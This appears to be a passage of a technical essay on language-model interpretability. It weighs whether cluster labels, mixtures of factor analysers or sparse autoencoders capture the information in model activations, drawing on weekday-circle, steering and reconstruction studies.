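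Suppose the unaltered model has a loss of 2.4 nats per token, replacing all activations with their overall mean raises it to 7.4, and replacing them with 1,000 centroids raises it to 3.4. The centroids then recover 80 per cent of the difference, but the added loss of 1 nat is large. For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues' ordinary models with 410 million and 160 million parameters differed by only 0.31 nats on Wikipedia text. Results from such a test should therefore include the added loss as well as the percentage. They should also include the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, since better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse ones on others in the average loss.

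To test the claim about every layer, the experimenter would have to replace activations with centroids at every layer, assigning new labels as the altered run proceeds. Layer 2 would process the centroids from layer 1, the experimenter would replace each result with its nearest centroid, and layer 3 would process those. With 2,048 clusters, each token could then pass at most 11 bits from one layer to the next. If the labels came from an unaltered run instead, the output would be the same as if only the last layer's activations were replaced, because each replacement would overwrite everything the previous layers computed.

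This version tests closure and sufficiency together, so a poor result could have several causes. The labels might leave out information that matters, or small errors might build up until the activations no longer resemble those used to fit the clusters. Starting with one layer and adding the others gradually would show where the loss rises.

Several controls would help to interpret the results:

- Same-label swaps at every token would replace the centroids with real activations. If swaps did much more damage than centroids, later layers would probably be responding to the unrelated offsets that swaps bring in.
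- Random partitions would show whether K-means had found especially useful borders. Shuffling the labels would be too easy to beat, because every centroid would then be close to the overall mean. A fairer control would pick K real activations at random as fixed centres and assign every other activation to the nearest one.
- Grouping activations by their current token would show how much the clusters add to knowing which word the model has just read.

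Researchers already run the one-layer version of this intervention with sparse autoencoders. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, replaces a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and averages the resulting loss over about 128,000 tokens. Using centroids instead of reconstructions would require few changes to the method.

No one seems to have published the full test, with bare cluster labels at every token and then at every layer, on an ordinary language model, though work on compressing models may contain one under another name. Rumbelow's reconstruction test and Tamkin and colleagues' frozen networks come close, but both preserve more information than a bare label.

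The closest result with centroids alone comes from machine translation. *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation* (2022) describes a model whose encoder reads the original sentence and whose decoder writes the translation. The decoder learned from both the encoder's continuous activations and their centroids, but it normally receives only the continuous activations when translating.

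Giving the decoder the cluster centres instead lowered its score on spBLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. The score fell by 4.1 points in a version trained with Indonesian as the bridge between other languages, and by 1.7 points in one trained with English. The centres therefore preserved much, but not all, of what the decoder needed, even though it had been trained with them. An ordinary language model has had no such training, so its performance could well fall further.

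The one-layer test would take little compute for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, since the experimenter has already assigned nearly 25 million of its activations to clusters. It would require running the model once more on part of the text those activations came from, replacing each token's activation with the centroid of its cluster.

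## What varies inside a cluster

Replacing every activation with its centroid would show how much the offsets matter in total, but not what information they carry. To learn what they carry, an experimenter can look for a property that varies within a cluster, change only that property, and measure whether the model's output changes.

### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in order, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday, and the twelve months in another. The days have this structure even though they seem ideal for cluster labels, since there are only seven and each has its own name. To find these shapes, the researchers grouped similar SAE directions and looked at the part of each activation that a group reconstructs.

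The activations for each day of the week gather at one corner of a seven-sided figure, with almost nothing between the corners, so seven labels would describe ordinary mentions of days well. But Engels and colleagues also plotted Mistral's layer-30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases lay closer to Sunday and the late ones closer to Tuesday. If all these phrases have the label "Monday", the time of day is in the offset.

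To test whether models use the circle, the experimenters asked them 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", which combine seven days with seven numbers. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The experimenters then changed the activation at the day's token by moving its position on the circle to another day's point and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

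This is good evidence that the models use the circle, but it also supports the view that the label is enough, because the inserted activation depended only on the new day and worked nearly as well as a real one. However, the questions left little information for an offset to contain, since only the number of days varied before the day's token, and the model could get that from the number's own token.

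Engels and colleagues also tested positions between the days. At layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the activation to 2,100 points, at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre. The day the model then ranked first depended on the angle. But the top-ranked day can't show whether the offset matters all the way between two days, because it switches once whether the probabilities change gradually or suddenly. If the probability of "Wednesday" falls gradually from 90 to 10 per cent on the way to "Thursday", the offset matters along the whole path. If the probability stays at 90 per cent until halfway and then drops suddenly, the offset matters only near the border.

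The shift for "very late on Monday" shows that Mistral represents the time of day in the offset, but the experiment didn't causally test whether the model uses it. The plot also comes from layer 30, whereas in the arithmetic task, changes at the day's token lost most of their effect around layers 15 to 17, when the model copied the day to the final token.

### Between one centroid and the next

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B from one centroid to another, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". The probabilities of the related output tokens changed smoothly along the way. They found similar changes when the model described temperatures in words or named colours from their numerical codes.

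If the border between two clusters is halfway along the path, every point in the first half has the label "Wednesday", so a probability that changes steadily over that half depends on the offset. The layers compute continuous functions, so any path from one answer to another passes through intermediate probabilities, even in a model that behaves like the steep logistic function. The width of the transition therefore matters, not just its smoothness. Bhalla and colleagues describe the changes as smooth and predictable, which suggests wide transitions but isn't a measurement of their width.

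The activations on the path must also be ones that real text produces, because artificial blends of two words can lead to answers that neither word gives. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, mixed the starting vectors of "apples" and "bananas" in different proportions and inserted the blends into questions for Llama 3. Llama 3's answer to whether the blend is red moved smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" rose. But when the question was about the most common colour, the answer was "green" for some blends in the middle, although it was red for apples and yellow for bananas.

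Ordinary text never contains such a blend. Every token in Llama 3 starts as one of a fixed list of vectors, so at the input the token's ID in the vocabulary identifies its vector exactly and the offset is always zero. The model still responds smoothly to points between these vectors. Therefore, a smooth response along an artificial path doesn't show that a label loses information on real text.

For weekdays, some of the missing evidence exists, because the phrase "very late on Monday" produces a real activation between two corners. This result and the smooth probabilities in Llama make it likely that a weekday's offset affects the output, but the two results come from different models and layers. A direct test would replace an activation from "very late on Monday" with one from "very early on Monday" and measure the change in the model's predictions.

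Marro and colleagues also varied how long a token lasts. They multiplied each earlier token's attention weight by a duration, d:

output = Σⱼ dⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ dⱼwⱼ,

where wⱼ is token j's weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and vⱼ is the information it passes on. If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. If a token's duration is 0.5, it counts for half as much as it normally would.

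One prompt repeated the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As the durations of the four words shrank, Llama 3's answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and finally 1. Over 200 counting tasks of this kind, the model gave on average about three distinct answers per task, 190 per cent more than the single answer it would give if it counted tokens. When whole sentences about purchases shrank, it gave 205 per cent more than that single answer.

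The models apparently base the count on a continuous quantity, the total attention that the words receive. Marro and colleagues conclude that a discrete interpretation is wrong. This conclusion follows for inputs with altered durations, but in normal use every duration is 1 and the total may take only a few separate values. The experiment also changed attention weights, not the offset of an activation within a cluster.

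### Clusters with their own coordinates

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, study offsets in ordinary text with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats each activation, x, as if a three-step process had produced it. The process picks a cluster k, picks a position within that cluster, and adds noise:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the cluster's centre, Wₖ contains a few directions (ten in their main models), and z contains the activation's coordinates along them. The activation's offset from the centre is a structured part, Wₖz, plus noise, ε, which is independent in each dimension of the activation. Each cluster has its own directions, much as in Budd and colleagues' theorem about the best reconstruction.

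The directions affect which cluster an activation belongs to. Suppose activations are single numbers, and two equally common clusters have centres at 0 and 8 and standard deviations of 5 and 1. K-means would assign an activation of 5 to the second cluster, because that centre is nearer. But 5 is three standard deviations from the second centre and only one from the first, and under the mixture model the first cluster is about eleven times as likely.

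After choosing a cluster, the model estimates the activation's coordinates within it, attributing part of the offset from the centre to noise. Suppose the centre is (10, 0), the only direction is (0, 1), and the noise variance is 0.25 in each dimension. For an activation of (10.2, 1), the estimated coordinate is 0.8, so the reconstruction is (10, 0.8). The model treats the remaining (0.2, 0.2) as noise.

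Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve of these mixtures to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran K-means on 4 million activations to get starting centres. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, noise and cluster frequencies to maximize the probability of 100 million activations from ordinary text. The table gives the average squared error on new text for some of these mixtures and for plain K-means.

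| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 1,000 clusters | 1.530 | 7.629 | 0.007 | 0.086 |
| K-means, 32,000 clusters | 1.104 | 5.966 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| MFA, 1,000 clusters | 1.098 | 5.430 | 0.005 | 0.064 |
| MFA, 32,000 clusters | 0.800 | 4.477 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| SAE | 0.592 | 4.595 | 0.023 | 0.038 |

Adding ten coordinates inside each of 1,000 clusters reduced the error at least as much as using 32 times as many clusters. A good part of the variation inside a cluster therefore runs along a few directions rather than at random. Shafran and colleagues' table shows exceptions to their claim that SAEs reconstruct activations better in every setting. At layer 8 of Llama, even plain K-means has a much lower error than the SAE, so that SAE may have been a poor match for the data.

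Some clusters are narrow, such as one for the word "in", and others cover a broad theme, such as films. A theme can also span several clusters. In the mixtures with 8,000 clusters, an automated judge compared 670 clusters with their three nearest neighbours, and 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of them. For example, happiness and surprise have separate clusters within a larger region for emotions. Cluster numbers alone don't show that two clusters are neighbours.

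### Moving the centre or the offset

One benchmark tests whether the model uses these offsets. The experimenter tries to change one fact by swapping part of an activation between prompts. Three tasks concern a place's continent, country or main language. The fourth uses multiple-choice questions, and the experimenter tries to change the position of the right answer in the list. For each task, an automatic procedure learns which parts of a description to swap.

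Shafran and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-2B twice, once with the full mixture and once with only the centres. The last column shows results for DAS, a supervised method that learns which directions to swap for each task. Scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Quantity to change | SAE | MFA, centres and offsets | MFA, centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
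| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The cluster centres were enough for continent, language and country, but accuracy for the position of the answer halved when the procedure couldn't use the offsets from those centres. This is the most direct evidence that a model uses information inside clusters, because the experiment changed what the procedure could swap while keeping the model and the task the same.

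Another control used a single factor analysis for all the activations, with as many directions as one cluster of the mixture. It scored only 35.0 per cent on the position of the answer. Clusters alone also did badly, but clusters and directions together reached 80.2 per cent. A plausible reason is that the same direction has different meanings in different clusters, so a coordinate is informative only if the cluster is known.

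On the other tasks, the single factor analysis did as well as the full mixture, so the continent can be described as a cluster or as a position along a few directions, and this test gives no reason to prefer the cluster. As with Rana's moves between answers, a successful swap also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the offsets, because the test measures only one property of the output.

These mixtures were much smaller than the ones in the reconstruction test, with 100 or 250 clusters for the multiple-choice task. With more clusters, each answer position might have had its own clusters, which would have raised the score for centres alone. The mixtures were also trained on data from the benchmark itself. This gave them an advantage over the SAEs, which other researchers had trained on general text.

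For ordinary text, the evidence about moving an activation within a cluster consists of examples. One cluster in Llama-3.1-8B is centred on the word "National". Moving an activation towards its centre makes words such as "Association", "Institute", "Museum" and "Championship" more likely to come next. Also moving the activation along one of the cluster's own directions makes "Register" and "Historic" more likely. A second direction does the same for "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and a third for "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress".

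If this pattern is typical, the label "National" gives a rough idea of what may follow, and the offset determines whether the text is about sport, politics or old buildings. A language model needs that distinction to predict the next word. But Shafran and colleagues don't report how often these moves succeed or compare them with moves in random directions. A large enough move could also take the activation out of the cluster.

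Their large steering experiment moved activations only towards centres:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

The coefficient α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which replaces the activation with the centre. The test used the prompt "I think that" with 250 randomly chosen centres per mixture. A language model scored the continuations on fluency and on how well they matched the cluster's theme. The median score for centres was about twice that for SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, though the centres did poorly at Llama's layer 8. Asking for the theme in the prompt worked better than using either centres or SAE features.

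More clusters didn't consistently improve the steering. The experiment shows that moving an activation to a cluster's centre is effective, but it includes no comparable test of moves within a cluster, so it can't show how much the offset adds.

### Curved sets and unassigned tokens

Bhalla and colleagues call shapes such as the weekday circle concept manifolds, meaning curved sets with few dimensions along which a concept varies. Other examples include ages, temperatures and colours. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. (They admit that the name is partly a hope, since real activations may not meet the mathematical definition of a manifold.)

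An SAE can represent a circle, such as the one for days of the week, in two ways. It can use the same few directions for every day, so that their strengths together give the position on the circle, or it can use a separate feature for each stretch of the circle. The second way is close to clustering, because one feature is on for Monday, another for Tuesday, and so on.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two. Many features overlapped on each manifold, and reconstructing a manifold took many more features than it had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some activated every ten years, recording the last digit, while others recorded the decade. No single feature showed that years form an ordered sequence.

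To find which features belong together, the researchers looked at how often features are active at the same time. Their model gives each pair a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how common each feature is and its links to the other features. Features for separate stretches of a circle have strong negative couplings. This method recovered the known manifolds for colours and temperature, and found a new one that orders scientific statements by how uncertain their measurements are.

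Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, cluster the activations themselves. Unlike the earlier evidence on gaps, their clustering covers single tokens of ordinary text pooled over many texts. They took 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences and studied nine models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families. They compressed each activation to 50 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together, and then applied HDBSCAN at every layer.

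A median of 44.7 per cent of tokens fell in a cluster, so more than half typically had no label. The share fell from about 65 per cent in early layers to about 40 per cent in later ones. Since UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are, these figures don't suggest that most activations sit in clear clusters. They don't prove a continuum either, because a cluster needed at least 50 members. A word that occurred 30 times in the sample couldn't have formed a cluster alone, however close together its activations were.

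Specht and colleagues treat each cluster as a manifold, but their method doesn't record where a token lies on the manifold. The method gives each token a degree of membership in each cluster, and they use these degrees to compare layers and models. They didn't intervene on the models, so the results don't show which distinctions the models use.

A language model classified each cluster by what best explained it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it attributed 93.4 per cent of the clusters to the tokens in them and the other 6.6 per cent to a combination of those tokens and the ones that followed. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 96.3 and 3.7 per cent. It attributed no clusters to the following tokens alone. The clusters therefore mostly reflect the tokens each model has just processed, and much of what distinguishes one prediction from another may be in the offsets.

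### The case for near-discrete behaviour

Many distinctions in language aren't gradual, such as the one between singular "is" and plural "are". After "the keys to the cabinet", a good model should strongly prefer "are", whether its activation represents the plural subject strongly or weakly. Training on grammatical text rewards this, so the later layers could learn a response as steep as the steep logistic function, and a network of continuous numbers could then behave almost exactly like one that stores a single bit.

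Several results fit this view. In the weekday task, a position that depended only on the day worked nearly as well as a full activation. Cluster centres alone were enough to change which continent the model assigned to a place. In X's easy process, swapping activations that had the same label barely changed the predictions, although the activations encoded finer beliefs.

But a near-discrete distinction doesn't make the whole activation discrete. If a model stores the subject's number, the verb's tense and the text's language as three separate bits, three labels describe them more naturally than one, which would need a cluster for every combination. Near-discrete grammatical distinctions are therefore better evidence for several labels per token than for one.

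The case also depends on which part of the output matters. Suppose one activation gives "are" a probability of 0.99 and another with the same label gives it 0.90, with "is" getting the rest. Both lead to the same word if the model always writes the most probable token. But the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.07 nats, more than three times the margin by which X's small transformers could fall short of the ideal observer. A label could therefore preserve the model's choice of words but lose information about its probabilities.

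Grammar doesn't fully determine the next word either. It may rule out "is" after a plural subject, but the choice among "are", "were" and "lay" depends on tense, topic and style. Some grammatical choices are matters of degree. "The team is" and "the team are" both occur, and their likelihood varies by country and context.

### Four descriptions of an activation

The alternatives to one label keep more of the activation but are harder to read. The table compares four with typical sizes. The SAE in the last row has 32,768 features, eight for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, and 64 of them are active at a time, as in one of the settings Bhalla and colleagues used.

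| Description | What it keeps | What a reader must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| One label from 32,000 | At most 15 bits | One cluster |
| Eight labels from a list of 10,000 | At most 91 bits | Eight codes and their combination |
| One label from 32,000 and ten coordinates | At most 15 bits, plus ten numbers | One cluster and a position on its own map |
| 64 directions from 32,768, with strengths | About 660 bits for the choice of directions, plus 64 numbers | 64 features and how they combine |

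The word "Monday" might appear inside a quotation in a French text, in a phrase about very late that day. A single label for its activation would probably record the day and might record the language. Several labels could record the day, the language and the quotation, but the time of day would need its own labels. A label with coordinates could place the activation towards the Tuesday side of the Monday cluster if time of day is among the ten main directions there. A sparse sum could contain all four facts, but it might spread the day and the time over several overlapping weekday features.

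Local coordinates are hard to learn as a whole because each cluster has its own. A model with 32,000 clusters and ten directions in each has 320,000 directions. An SAE has far fewer, and all activations share them. The axes within a cluster also aren't fixed, because rotating them leaves the statistical model unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore don't give each axis a meaning. They interpret an activation's position by comparing the activation with its nearest neighbours in the same cluster.

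Shafran and colleagues compared the readability of MFA and SAE descriptions by measuring what share of an activation's parts, weighted by length, a judge could interpret. The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs. The gap is probably smaller in practice. An MFA description has only two parts, the centre and the structured offset. The centre is likely to be much longer because it includes the large component that all activations share, so a readable centre would be enough for a high score even if nobody could interpret the offset. The judging also differed. People decided whether an MFA offset placed the activation among similar examples, while a language model decided whether a ready-made description of each SAE feature fitted the text.
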